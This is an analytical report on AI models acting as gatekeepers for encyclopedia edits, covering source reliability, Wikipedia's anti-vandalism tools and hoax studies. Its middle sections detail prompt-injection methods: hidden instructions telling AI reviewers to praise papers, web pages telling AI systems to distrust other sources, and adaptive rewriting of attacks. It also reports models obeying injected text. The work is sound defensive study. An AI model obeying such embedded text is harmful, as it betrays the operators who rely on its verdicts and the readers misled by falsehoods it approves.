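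Counting domains can't show what a citation supports. In an article on a conspiracy theory about the Clintons, one of the InfoWars citations supports the statement that InfoWars has published articles promoting the theory, and InfoWars is a good source for that. The article's next sentence cites InfoWars again and presents its compilations as based on public records and witness accounts, which is a much worse use of the source.

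Grok chose these sources when writing articles, so they don't show which sources it accepts from contributors. McGrady asked Grok how it ranked sources for Grokipedia. For biographies, its answer put people's own verified posts on X in the top group and peer-reviewed profiles in the second. McGrady doubts that a model can reliably explain its own workings, and Grok at first rejected Savage's blog post because Savage had written it himself.

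### Untrusted text on trusted domains

A website's rating describes its usual content, but a submitter needs to cite only one page. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) shows how often a page differs from what its domain suggests. The study classified about 594,000 citations from 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and their Grokipedia counterparts by the work cited instead of the website. Of the 584 citations with URLs in the opinion sections of six large news sites, 89% were opinion or advocacy. On YouTube, a little under half of the cited videos came from companies, news organisations and other institutions, and the rest came from private individuals.

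Counting academic websites and counting academic works can lead to opposite conclusions about which encyclopedia relies more on academic sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most cited domains and only two among Wikipedia's. Mehdizadeh and colleagues found that academic works made up about 2.7 times as large a share of citations on Wikipedia as on Grokipedia. The studies used different samples, the second drawn from articles from September 2026, which may explain part of the difference. But about 10% of the Wikipedia citations in the second study link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive, and a count of academic domains misses these even though most of the books are academic.

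Submitters can make a page seem more trustworthy than it is, for example by using a look-alike address that differs slightly from a trusted one. In 2022 researchers exposed a Russian campaign, known as Doppelganger, that copied the websites of Der Spiegel, The Guardian and other news outlets at such addresses. Software that compares the complete address with a list will detect the difference, but a model that judges by the look of a name may not. Khan and colleagues found that one model preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its handle on X. They warn that attackers could exploit the way models recognise names, though they document no real case. In SearchGEO, pages that imitated an institution or expert also fooled some models.

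A lapsed domain is harder to notice because the address is the same one that people trusted. The Hairpin, an American women's website, closed in 2018. A new owner later acquired the expired domain and filled it with AI-written articles. A list that still rated the old publication would have applied that rating to the new articles, so the gatekeeper needs to know when a domain last changed owners.

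University and government websites often accept files from the public, for example through application forms. In 2023 scammers uploaded advertisements for hacking services to the official sites of several US states and universities this way. A .gov or .edu domain shows what kind of institution runs the website, but a file can appear there without anyone at the institution having read it.

Contributor and sponsored pages put outside writing under a publication's name. In 2013 Forbes's website published a flattering article about the financier Jeffrey Epstein, who had been convicted of a sex offence. The contributor named as its author later said a public relations firm had supplied the text and paid him $600 to post it. Forbes removed the article in 2019. A gatekeeper that treated it as ordinary Forbes reporting would have relied on Epstein's own publicity.

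Fraudsters hijack a genuine journal by setting up a website under its name and registration number, then use its reputation to charge authors for publication. Anna Abalkina, a researcher at the Free University of Berlin, found 67 hijacked journals that had got into Scopus. In some cases Scopus listed articles from the fake journal, and in others its page for the real journal linked to the fake website. The board that selects journals for Scopus had approved only the real journals.

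Grok's own text can become a source for Grokipedia when users post it on social networks. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations in Grokipedia to conversations with Grok that users had shared on X. In one conversation, a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt. Grok called some of its answer speculative, but a claim from the answer went into the introduction of Verhofstadt's Grokipedia entry. The domain, X, doesn't show that the same model wrote both the source and the entry.

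A gatekeeper can catch some of these cases by reading the page instead of judging by the domain, but pages are hard to classify. Mehdizadeh and colleagues had two AI models classify a sample of 400 citations, and the models disagreed on 18%. Two people then classified 50 of the disputed citations and agreed with each other on only 15. If telling reporting from advocacy is that hard, a gatekeeper should record its classification as uncertain.

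### Good sources with no reputation

The perennial sources list covers only 880 domains. Editors add a source when people keep arguing about it, so the local newspaper in a furniture company's town will probably never appear. If a gatekeeper accepted only sources rated generally reliable, it would reject about seven out of eight citations in the Wikipedia articles that Triedman and Mantzarlis studied. Most of the rejected citations are probably fine, since most link to sites that nobody has rated.

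Leaving the choice to the model doesn't solve this. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested preferred large newspapers, but a small local paper is more likely to have reported the opening of a furniture shop. The models also slightly favoured newspapers from the place in question, which may partly offset this. Song and colleagues' results are more worrying, because models often passed over a better item from a website they avoided. A gatekeeper that did the same could reject the correct date from a local paper and accept the wrong one from a national paper.

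Source ratings also vary by language, because each language edition of Wikipedia decides for itself which sources to trust. The Persian edition relies heavily on Iranian state media that the English one mostly avoids. An operator that applied the English list worldwide would also have few ratings for newspapers in, say, Slovenian.

These false rejections are hard to measure because a contributor whose village newspaper is rejected as a source may give up, leaving the old entry in place. An operator could estimate the loss by submitting true changes supported only by small or foreign-language sources, then resubmitting the same changes with well-known ones. If the acceptance rate rises sharply, the gatekeeper is relying too much on reputation. It should at least treat an unrated source as unknown rather than bad.

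### Is this source placed to know?

The gatekeeper can ask whether the speaker is in a position to make this particular claim, instead of whether the website is generally good. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) develops a strict version of this approach for AI agents that choose software packages. In their test, a package's description falsely said that it had replaced a competing package whose development had stopped. Each publisher wrote only its own description and gave the agent no instructions.

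The attack worked in 51% of decisions across 13 models, with rates from 0% to 88% depending on the model. It often worked even though the competing package's record showed a more recent release. A valid digital signature on the attacker's package hardly helped, and in half of the replies the model gave the signature as a reason to believe the claim. The signature proved who published the package, but not whether the publisher's claim about someone else's package was true. A trusted domain can mislead a model in the same way.

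Louck and colleagues' rule needs the speaker *s*, the subject *u* and the kind of claim *p*:

admissible if s = u, or if s is in AUTHORITY(p)

AUTHORITY(p) is the set of parties that the operator has designated to make claims of that kind. So a publisher may describe its own package, and a recognised security team may report a flaw in any package, but a competitor may do neither for a rival's package. Once a model has worked out what each sentence is about, software can apply the rule without judging whether the claim is true.

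When the researchers removed the sentences that broke the rule, they stopped 130 of 131 successful attacks and changed none of 348 choices between honest packages. Presenting each description as the publisher's own statement did not help. The attack still worked in all 72 cases, because the model repeated the attribution and then relied on the claim anyway. Adding a warning that the claims were unverified reduced the number of successful attacks to 51. It therefore seems better to enforce the rule in software than to rely on the model to apply it.

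Nobody has tested the rule on an encyclopedia, where it would need changes. For a founding date, the company is the subject, and the official register is an obvious authority on when the company registered. A newspaper is neither, so the strict rule would exclude nearly all journalism. A looser version would treat as the speaker whoever gave the newspaper the date or issued the document it relied on. It would have favoured Casio over the BBC on the F-91W.

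A subject's statement about himself is the hardest test. Suppose a researcher cites his own web page to show that he has changed universities, that a paper listed under his name was written by someone else with the same name, and that an inquiry cleared him of misconduct. Wikipedia's usual preference for independent sources would count against all three claims, although its rules make exceptions for simple facts about oneself. The strict rule allows all three because he is writing about himself.

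Neither result is satisfactory. The researcher knows where he works and which papers he wrote, and his word should count for a lot on both unless he has something to gain by misreporting them, as he might by disowning a retracted paper. He also knows whether he heard from the inquiry, but he has a strong reason to misreport its verdict, which the university that held the inquiry can confirm. So the gatekeeper has to ask whether a source has a motive to mislead and whether someone else is better placed to know, as well as whether the source has standing. It can judge Savage's blog post by the same questions, since he knew which articles he had written but was less well placed to say what National Review had published.

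Louck and colleagues acknowledge that their rule misses false claims a publisher makes about its own product, including a stronger attack that other researchers had already published. A furniture company that wants to seem older than it is could list 1987 as its founding year on its own website, and the rule would accept it.

The rule also depends on knowing who published a source. A package registry ties every description to an account, but anyone can set up a web page in a company's name. If a company's long-standing domain hasn't changed hands and the page isn't a user's upload, the domain is good evidence that the company published the page, but much weaker evidence that the page is correct.

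For a database with a few dozen fields, an operator could list the best source for each one, such as the owner for opening hours and the register for the legal name. Closures are harder, because an owner who has gone out of business may never update the entry, and the first person to report it may be a passer-by with no connection to the business.

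## Can a submission give the gatekeeper instructions?

A list of the best source for each field helps only if the model follows it, and the model receives that list as text in the same input as the submission and the linked pages. Ordinary software keeps commands and data apart, so if somebody types "approve" into a date field, the database stores the word or reports an error. A language model works out what to do from the meaning of everything it reads. If the furniture company's history page contains a sentence telling the reviewing AI to accept 1987, the operator would call that sentence data, but to the model it looks much like the policy, which also consists of written instructions.

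*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) traces prompt injection to this mixture, because applications have no reliable way to separate instructions from data. Developers can label the operator's part and train models to give it priority. This makes a model less likely to follow instructions in a web page, but doesn't rule it out.

### Orders and false statements

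A submitter can put an instruction in the form itself or on a linked page. The operator knows which account filled in the form, can limit the length of each field, and can publish the contents in a log where other people may notice an odd request. A linked page has room for a longer instruction and can hide it from visitors, for example in white text on a white background or in the page's code. The page's owner may not know the instruction is there. For example, if a program fetches a newspaper article together with the readers' comments, an instruction in a comment reaches the model as part of the article.

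A model that follows a web page's order to approve a change has wrongly treated a source as its operator, but a model that accepts a page's false statement that the company opened in 1987 may have done its job properly, given what it read. An operator can therefore tell the model never to follow instructions on web pages, but can't tell it to reject every factual claim it finds there.

Some text is phrased as a statement but works as an instruction. For example, a note claiming that the operator's staff have already checked the date is meant to stop the gatekeeper from checking it. Several of Hu's safety monitors were vulnerable to such text and treated a bare claim of authorization almost like a verified one.

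### Hidden instructions in research papers

The closest real case comes from scientific publishing. Referees advise a journal or conference whether to accept a paper, and some now give the paper to a chatbot. The author is then in much the same position as a submitter, because most of the model's input is the author's text.

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that 17 papers from 14 institutions in eight countries contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers, according to the copy of its article in AI Incident Database's *'Positive review only'* (2025). Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 such papers on the preprint server arXiv. The journal Nature also found 18 in its own search, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding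 Secret Messages in Their Papers*.

The authors hid their instructions in white or microscopic letters. In Lin's sample, ten papers contained a request for a favourable review, three contained a request to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained an outline for the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. The instructions in several papers had identical wording, which suggests that researchers copied them from one another.

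Eighteen is a minimum because an author could hide an instruction in the version submitted to a conference and delete it before posting the paper publicly. Lin found no hidden instructions on four other preprint servers, so the practice may have been mostly limited to computer scientists.

One author defended the text as a trap for referees who used AI against the rules. Lin finds this hard to believe, because all the instructions he found favoured the author, and a neutral instruction, such as one to review a different paper, would have caught those referees just as well.

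### Did the instructions work?

The crude requests hidden in real papers may have had little effect. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a small test in which researchers added a similar request to two rejected papers and had GPT-4o review them five times. The reviews still mentioned weaknesses, although the hidden text asked GPT-4o not to. GPT-4o also rated the papers very highly without the hidden text, so the request for praise could hardly raise the ratings.

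The same project wrote more careful instructions, which worked better. *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It* (2025) reports that, in tests on 26 rejected papers with four commercial models, these instructions could reliably change the tone of a review or disrupt it altogether. Lin cites a 2024 experiment in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in his own trials hidden text had no effect when the user had explicitly asked the model for criticism. Telling a gatekeeper model to look for reasons to reject may therefore give some protection.

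A reviewing system's scores can stay nearly the same under attack even if the system does not resist manipulation. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several AI reviewing systems on 50 rejected papers containing manipulative text hidden from human reviewers. One system noticed the manipulation in eight papers. It usually treated the text as a serious ethical violation, but sometimes as an accident that the authors should clean up. Two other systems' scores barely changed. In one, the model that combined the reviews never received the injected instruction, which may explain the result. The other gives nearly every paper a score between 4 and 6, which left little room for an attack to change the score.

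### The conferences' response

Conferences first made the practice an offence. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) notes that the International Conference on Learning Representations classified hidden instructions as research misconduct for 2026. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned them and screened papers with detectors. It also put them in the same category as collusion, which can lead to the rejection of an author's other papers. ICML's ethics statement, which Nair quotes, compares the practice to bribery, where offering a bribe is misconduct even though the reviewer should not accept it.

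ICML then used hidden instructions itself, to catch referees who used AI after agreeing not to. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the file telling a language model to use both in its review. The chance of drawing any particular pair is less than one in ten billion, so a review that contained both phrases almost certainly came from a model that had read the instruction. People also checked every match.

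The organisers caught 506 referees, who had written 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews. They rejected 497 papers as a penalty. The method is easy to avoid, so it probably caught only referees who pasted a chatbot's answer without reading it closely.

In the organisers' tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. This is the more important result for gatekeepers, because the models acted on text that came from the document and not from the person using them. The instruction was to include two odd phrases in a review, which doesn't obviously hurt anyone, so a model that obeys it may still refuse an order to approve a paper.

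The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) hid similar instructions in its 2026 submissions. A gatekeeper that finds such text may not be able to tell who put it there. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer saw the instruction after converting a paper to another format, and rejected the paper because he thought its authors had added it. He withdrew the objection after finding hidden instructions in a second paper. The organisers have since told referees who notice the text not to penalise the authors.

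Hidden text doesn't show who added it. If a gatekeeper discarded every source that contained an instruction, a rival could get a true founding date rejected by posting an instruction in the comments under the newspaper article that supports it.

### Injected text on the open web

Khodayari and colleagues measured how often such text appears on web pages. They searched 1.2 billion URLs from an October 2025 web crawl for nearly 4,000 known phrases, then checked the matches by hand or in groups of similar cases. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts.

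This is a lower bound, because a phrase search misses new wordings, most other languages and text inside images. It also misses pages that show the instruction only to particular AI systems, which a submitter's server could be set up to do. The number may be rising. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google study that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google drew on a collection of two to three billion crawled pages a month.

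More than half of the injections were meant to disrupt whatever program read the page, typically by making it produce nonsense. About 1,500 were meant to improve somebody's reputation, and 502 of these were demands for positive reviews. On one website, 540 pages contained hidden instructions for AI systems to treat the page as the authority on its subject and distrust every other source, which is close to what a dishonest submitter would want. A gatekeeper that obeyed would stop comparing sources, which is its main way of finding a false date.

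Many injections were defensive, including around 4,000 meant to protect personal information or copyright, for instance by forbidding AI companies to train on the page. An honest local newspaper might well include one. Even a page that explains prompt injection can set off a filter. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens a report on the subject with a note telling AI agents not to follow the examples below it. Fewer than half of the phrase matches in the web crawl were real injections, and the false alarms included tutorials and news articles.

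Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the injections worked by asking 13 models to summarize 100 of the pages. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials.

| What the model received | Followed the injected text | Produced an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text only | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The page's HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
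| The server's full response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text was the most dangerous format because it removes the signs that a passage was hidden. For example, white letters on a white background become ordinary words. Gatekeepers are exposed to this because stripping a page down to its text is an easy and common way to prepare it for a model. The low rates for the longer formats are partly misleading, because many models could not handle so much input and failed before they produced a usable summary.

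Small models did worst, following 8% of the plain-text injections. The closed commercial models followed only 5 in 800 across all formats and pointed out the injection in a quarter of the trials. In six trials, a model identified the instruction as malicious but followed it anyway.

Most of these injections were unrelated to approval and had not been adapted to the model or the task. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the risk from text that a gatekeeper comes across by chance than about the risk from a submitter who has prepared a page for it.

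### How well do current models resist?

AI companies report tests of prompt injection in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack rate so far on a benchmark by Gray Swan, an outside security company. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later system card, reports further improvement in resisting instructions in web pages and other outside material.

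A model's benchmark record helps an operator choose a model, but attacks may succeed at a very different rate in the operator's own system. In February 2026 Anthropic published figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in different settings. As VentureBeat reports, one attack failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts the success rate reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Newer models resist attacks better, so these rates are out of date, but the gap between settings is still a reason for operators not to rely on a figure from somebody else's software.

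If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about eight attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6%. The much slower rise suggests that attacks succeeded almost immediately in some situations and failed nearly every time in others. An attacker who can choose among thousands of database entries can look for the situations where attacks succeed easily.

Many tests use a fixed list of attacks. Suppose a gatekeeper resists 998 of the 1,000 wordings on a list, an attack success rate of 0.2%. A submitter who finds one of the other two can reuse it in every later submission and, if it works reliably, succeed almost every time. The 0.2% rate applies to a submitter who picks wordings from the list at random. It also doesn't measure resistance to other wordings, and developers may have trained the model on the listed ones.

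An adaptive attack uses the model's response to improve the next attempt. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) describes one against AI reviewers. The attacker sends a paper with hidden text to a stand-in reviewer, and another model reads the resulting review and rewrites the text. This repeats until the paper gets 10 out of 10, and the attacker then sends the text to the real target. Someone attacking a gatekeeper could practise this way on any publicly available model, without leaving failed attempts in the operator's log.

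AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, compared the two methods in a test of jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get harmful answers from a model. Fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play, succeeded in at most 0.2% of cases, with about 50,000 attempts against each model. Nearly all the confirmed successes came from attacks in which another model rewrote the request after a refusal, usually within one or two rewrites. The rates don't carry over to gatekeepers because jailbreaks and injections are different problems, but the difference between the methods is still a reason to test gatekeepers against both.

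### Why false evidence worked better than orders

In SearchGEO, the test of planted search results, hidden instructions succeeded in 0.3% of cases on average, while the most effective false evidence succeeded in 37.2%. This experiment does not show that prompt injection in general hardly matters any more.

The cleanest comparison is between hidden orders and hidden factual claims, because Chen and colleagues hid both in the same places on the same visible pages. Across 13 models and 44 questions, the orders worked in 2 of 572 cases and the claims in 14. Changing an order into a factual claim therefore helped the attacker, but 8 of the 14 successes came from one model, Gemini 3 Flash.

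That change can't explain why forged authorities and groups of planted pages did much better still, because the hidden claims were also false evidence. The more successful attacks presented their false evidence openly, on pages that looked like ordinary sources.

Chen and colleagues think that safety training has taught models to recognise explicit instructions, and that false evidence gets past this training because it contains none. That is plausible, but the models in the ICML result followed more than 80% of harmless orders, so they can't have learned to ignore every instruction in a document. They may have learned to recognise orders that look hostile, such as one to promote an unknown product to somebody with diabetes. The settings also differ, since a referee gives the model one document instead of competing search results. A gatekeeper that receives a single link is closer to the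 referee's situation.

SearchGEO also used fixed instructions, so the 0.3% figure doesn't estimate what a persistent attacker could achieve. For an attacker who wants to spend little effort, the results suggest that false evidence works better than instructions. Including an instruction may reduce the attacker's chances, because detecting it gives the model a reason to distrust the whole page.

### When the verdict is the prize

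Much of the research on prompt injection concerns AI agents that can send email, spend money or delete files, and a common defence is to restrict what the agent can do. Limiting a gatekeeper to answering yes or no prevents those actions, but it still leaves the gatekeeper able to say yes, which is all the submitter wants.

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, separate two properties that make this clearer. An agent has instruction integrity if each of its actions goes back to an instruction from an authorised user. It has judgment integrity if irrelevant additions to the evidence don't change its decision:

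J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here q is the operator's question, d is the evidence, and J is the verdict. Any added text that doesn't affect the right answer is δ, and ⊕ means inserting it into the evidence. For a gatekeeper, q might be whether to change the founding year, and δ might be an order to approve or a paragraph praising the company's honesty.

Qu and colleagues' example of a paper that describes itself as widely admired by leading experts shows why the second property is needed. The description contains no command, so a model that reviews the paper more generously after reading it has followed only its operator's instructions, but the review is still wrong.

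Judgment integrity is also much harder to enforce. A system can plan its actions from the operator's request alone, so that no web page can change which tools it uses. This doesn't protect the verdict, because the gatekeeper has to read the page to judge it. Even if one model reads the page and another decides, the submitter can still influence what the first model passes on. Qu and colleagues reviewed eleven defences for AI agents. Five partly protected the agent's judgment, mostly by detecting injected text, and six didn't protect it at all.

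Under their definition, added text is irrelevant if it doesn't change the answer that a correct reasoner would give. Orders and boasts clearly qualify, but an invented local-history page that gives 1987 is a less clear case. It doesn't change when the company opened, but a careful reader who couldn't detect the forgery would reasonably give it some weight. A gatekeeper could therefore ignore every order and all praise and still publish the false date, because judgment integrity protects how it weighs evidence but doesn't make the evidence true.

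An operator can test part of this directly. *When AI reviews science* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 reviewed different versions of the same paper. The researchers changed one thing at a time, such as how assertively the claims were worded. In another test, they answered the model's criticisms with a confident rebuttal that contained no evidence. They measured the effect by how much the score changed on a scale from 0 to 10.

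To test a gatekeeper, the operator would submit each proposed edit twice, with and without an irrelevant passage, and count how often the verdict differed. Switches from acceptance to rejection count too, because a rival may want to keep out a true correction. The test should include many borderline edits, because their verdicts are the most easily altered.

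## How well has Wikipedia caught false information?

Volunteers have edited Wikipedia since 2001, and the site keeps nearly every version of every page, so researchers can see how long a falsehood lasted and who removed it. Most edits appear immediately, and people and programs look for bad ones afterwards, whereas a gatekeeper checks edits before they go live.

### The checks, in order

Suppose a new user of the English Wikipedia changes a furniture company's founding year from 1994 to 1987 and adds a footnote to a local history website. Two automatic checks run before the software saves the edit, but neither is likely to flag the changed date. Edit filters compare the edit with rules that volunteers have written, such as a rule against newcomers deleting most of a page. A filter can block the edit, warn the user or just label the edit for review. The link blacklist stops any edit that adds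 a link to a listed site.

On most pages, readers see the new date as soon as the software saves it. A program called ClueBot NG scores the edit within seconds and restores the old version if the change looks like vandalism. Volunteer patrollers also scan a feed of recent edits, and any editor can add a page to a watchlist to follow changes to it. Probably nobody watches the furniture company's page, and the feed moves fast. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator*, a page on the public task tracker of Wikipedia's developers, reports about 4.5 million edits a month to the English edition in 2025, excluding those by bots.

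On a small share of English Wikipedia's articles, those under "pending changes" protection, visitors who haven't logged in keep seeing the old version until a trusted editor accepts the new one. Reviewers check for vandalism, libel and copied text but aren't expected to confirm each fact, so a wrong year might well pass. The German edition similarly delays newcomers' edits on nearly all its articles.

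New articles get more attention. A new user normally has to submit one as a draft, which a volunteer reviews before it joins the encyclopedia. More experienced users can publish directly, and patrollers check the article afterwards. Wikipedia asks search engines not to list such an article until a patroller has approved it or 90 days have passed. Editors can delete an article at any time, immediately if it is a blatant hoax and otherwise after a discussion.

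Filters, the blacklist, pending changes and draft review act before ordinary readers see an edit. ClueBot NG, patrollers, watchlists and deletion act afterwards. Of the earlier checks, only draft review routinely involves looking at sources, and reviewers do this mainly to judge whether the subject deserves an article.

### ClueBot NG

ClueBot NG is the closest thing on Wikipedia to an unattended gatekeeper, although it removes published edits instead of approving proposed ones. Volunteers built it in 2010 by training a neural network on edits that people had labelled as vandalism or legitimate. The network scores each new edit using features such as the words added and the amount of text deleted.

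The developers set the score threshold by first deciding what share of good edits they were willing to revert by mistake. They then ran the network on a separate set of random edits that people had checked, and chose the threshold at which it would have reverted that share of the good ones. They first accepted a share of 0.5% and soon lowered it to 0.25%, at which they expected to catch more than half of all vandalism.

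A rate of 0.25% sounds tiny, but it is a share of all good edits, and an editor who had reviewed hundreds of the bot's reverts wanted to know how many of the reverts were wrong. The argument is in Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), the public discussion of whether to approve the bot. The editor's sum can be written as:

share of reverts that are wrong = f(1 − v) / [f(1 − v) + cv]

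Here v is the share of edits that are vandalism, c is the share of vandalism that the bot catches, and f is the share of good edits that it reverts. With v at 10%, c at 60% and f at 0.25%, 3.6% of the bot's reverts are mistakes, or one in 28. At 2,500 reverts a day, that made 90 mistakes a day, most of them affecting newcomers with fewer than ten edits. The editor thought these newcomers were unlikely to come back. The bot's developer answered that nobody had shown that they would leave, and that halving the patrollers' work justified the mistakes.

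If only 2% of edits were vandalism, the same settings would make about 17% of the reverts wrong.

After more complaints, the developer raised the threshold until the bot made no mistakes on the 963 good edits in the test set, and estimated that it would now wrongly revert about 0.1% of good edits. That was optimistic for so small a sample, since a bot that wrongly reverts 0.3% of good edits would still make no mistakes on the test set about 6% of the time. According to the bot's documentation, it catches about 40% of vandalism at the 0.1% setting, compared with about 55% at 0.25%. One critic had worried that the stricter setting might reduce correct and wrong reverts in the same proportion, leaving the share of reverts that were wrong unchanged. With the documented catch rates, and if 10% of edits are vandalism, that share would fall from 3.9% to 2.2%.

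One of the bot's fixed rules is that it reverts the same user on the same page at most once a day, so a newcomer whose good edit it removes can make the edit again.

*When the Levee Breaks* (2013) studied four periods in early 2011 when the bot ClueBot NG was down for days or weeks. Bad edits stayed up almost twice as long. Other editors reverted a smaller share of edits during those periods, but they reverted the rest later. So for this kind of edit, the bot mainly made reverts happen sooner.

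ClueBot NG now reverts far fewer edits than it once did. *What is the monthly edit rate of ClueBot NG?* (Samwalton9-WMF, 2023), a question posted from a Wikimedia Foundation account, gives 1,500 to 2,500 reverts a day from 2010 to early 2013 and 150 to 200 a day from late 2022 to mid-2023. The bot's maintainer said that, as far as he knew, nobody had retrained the model or changed its thresholds since its approval. He suspected that limits on computing power had held the bot back since 2022. Other possible explanations are that other tools stop more vandalism first or that there is less vandalism.

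Over the same years, the share of ClueBot NG's reverts that somebody reversed fell from about 16% to 8%. This share is only a rough guide to the bot's mistakes. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, people reversed an average of 10% of the reverts by anti-vandalism bots on nine Wikipedias, but some of those people may have been the vandals themselves.

These figures are weak evidence of whether Wikipedia would catch a false founding date. ClueBot NG compares an edit with past vandalism and does not check the cited source. A change from 1994 to 1987 with a neatly formatted reference looks like the honest corrections that editors make every day.

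### A threshold that did not travel

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, now offers its own tool, Automoderator, which any language edition can adopt. Its developers estimated from the Indonesian edition that a certain threshold would keep wrong reverts to about 1%. Early in 2026, an analyst worked out what Automoderator would have done at that threshold during one week on the Simple English Wikipedia, which uses basic vocabulary.

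It would have reverted about 580 of 4,508 edits, while the site's people and bots had together reverted 509. The Foundation's staff did not believe editors were missing so much bad material, and concluded the threshold was probably wrong for this edition. A company that sold the same gatekeeper to several databases could easily make this mistake, because an error rate measured on one stream of submissions is weak evidence of the error rate on another.

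### How long did hoaxes last?

The best measurements of deliberate deception concern whole articles about things that don't exist. In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) collected 21,218 articles that English Wikipedia editors had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted. They measured the time between a patroller's first check of each article and the flag.

| Time since the patroller's check | Share of these hoaxes flagged |
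|---|---|
| One hour | 90% |
| One day | 92% |
| One week | 94% |
| One month | 96% |
| One year | about 99% |

Detection is quick at first because patrollers look at 80% of new articles within an hour of creation. After the first day, detection slows sharply. Half of the hoaxes that survived that day lasted at least another month, and 18% lasted at least another year.

Patrollers also missed more hoaxes than the table suggests. They flagged 12,901 but let 2,692 through, about 17% of the total, so other editors must have caught some of those soon afterwards.

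Most hoaxes had few readers. Those that lasted at least a week got a median of three views a day, slightly fewer than genuine articles created on the same days. But 24 of them got more than 10,000 views each. At least one non-fiction book also repeated a hoax, presenting a made-up Aboriginal god called Jar'Edo Wens as a real deity before anyone noticed the hoax in 2015. Another hoax, about a made-up war called the Bicholim conflict, passed an extra quality review and held Wikipedia's "good article" status for about five years.

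### What the survivors had in common

Kumar and colleagues compared 301 successful hoaxes, which had lasted at least a month with at least five views a day, with genuine articles and with hoaxes that patrollers caught. The successful hoaxes were longer than the genuine articles, with a median of 134 words against 71. They also had more of the links, tables and other formatting typical of Wikipedia than the failed hoaxes, which were almost entirely plain text.

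Editors also misjudged genuine articles by their appearance. Articles that they wrongly flagged as hoaxes, and later cleared, had fewer links than successful hoaxes. Honest newcomers who don't know how to format a page are therefore more at risk of rejection than hoaxers who do.

The accounts that created the articles differed more sharply. About 3% of genuine articles came from accounts less than an hour old, compared with 25% of successful hoaxes and 60% of failed ones.

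Some hoaxers seem to have mentioned their invented subjects in other Wikipedia articles to make them look real, much as someone might plant several web pages that agree. A real subject usually appears in other articles long before it gets one of its own. When a successful hoax had an earlier mention, that mention was less than an hour old in 24% of cases, compared with under 5% for genuine articles. Users who had not logged in wrote 45% of the first mentions of hoaxes, compared with 19% for genuine articles. Kumar and colleagues suspect, but could not prove, that many of these users were the hoaxers.

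### People against a classifier

To test how convincing the hoaxes were, Kumar and colleagues showed people pairs of articles, one genuine and one a hoax, and asked which was the hoax. They made 320 pairs from 64 successful hoaxes and 64 genuine articles of similar length and formatting, and collected ten judgements on each pair. People were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier the researchers had trained on the traits above was right 86% of the time.

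The comparison favored the classifier, because the people saw only the articles and were not allowed to search the web or follow the references, while the classifier also had the creator's editing history and the links between other articles. When the researchers gave the classifier only the appearance of each page, it scored 47%, no better than guessing. A language model that judges a submission by the quality of its writing and formatting would have the same problem.

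On a larger test set with equal numbers of hoaxes and genuine articles, the full classifier was right 92% of the time. Hoaxes are much rarer on the live site, so most of the articles it flagged there would probably be genuine. But it worked as a way to choose articles for a person to check. It found an article about a popcorn entrepreneur called Steve Moertel, which had lasted six years and eleven months, and an editor confirmed that it was a hoax.

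*Hoaxpedia* (2024) tested a classifier that used only the dates of an article's revisions. With 100 genuine articles for every hoax, it caught 69% of the hoaxes, and 97% of the articles it flagged were hoaxes. The classifier received the dates as calendar months, so it may partly have learned which years had many hoaxes. A gatekeeper could not use this method on a new submission, which has no revisions yet.

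### The hoaxes nobody found

All of these studies rely on detected hoaxes, which are probably the less convincing ones. The 90% figure is the share of eventually detected hoaxes that editors caught within an hour. If another 5,000 hoaxes were still undetected when Kumar and colleagues collected their data, the true figure would be about 73%. The number of undetected hoaxes is unknown and could be 500 or 50,000.

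*The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) used a smaller public list of hoaxes that editors had discovered outside new-page patrol. This list contains more of the hoaxes that were hard to catch. Most hoaxes on the list dated from 2005 to 2007, and the numbers fell from 2008. The start of patrolling in November 2007 explains part of the fall. Recent hoaxes have also had less time to be discovered, so the list would show some decline even if people had kept creating hoaxes at the same rate.

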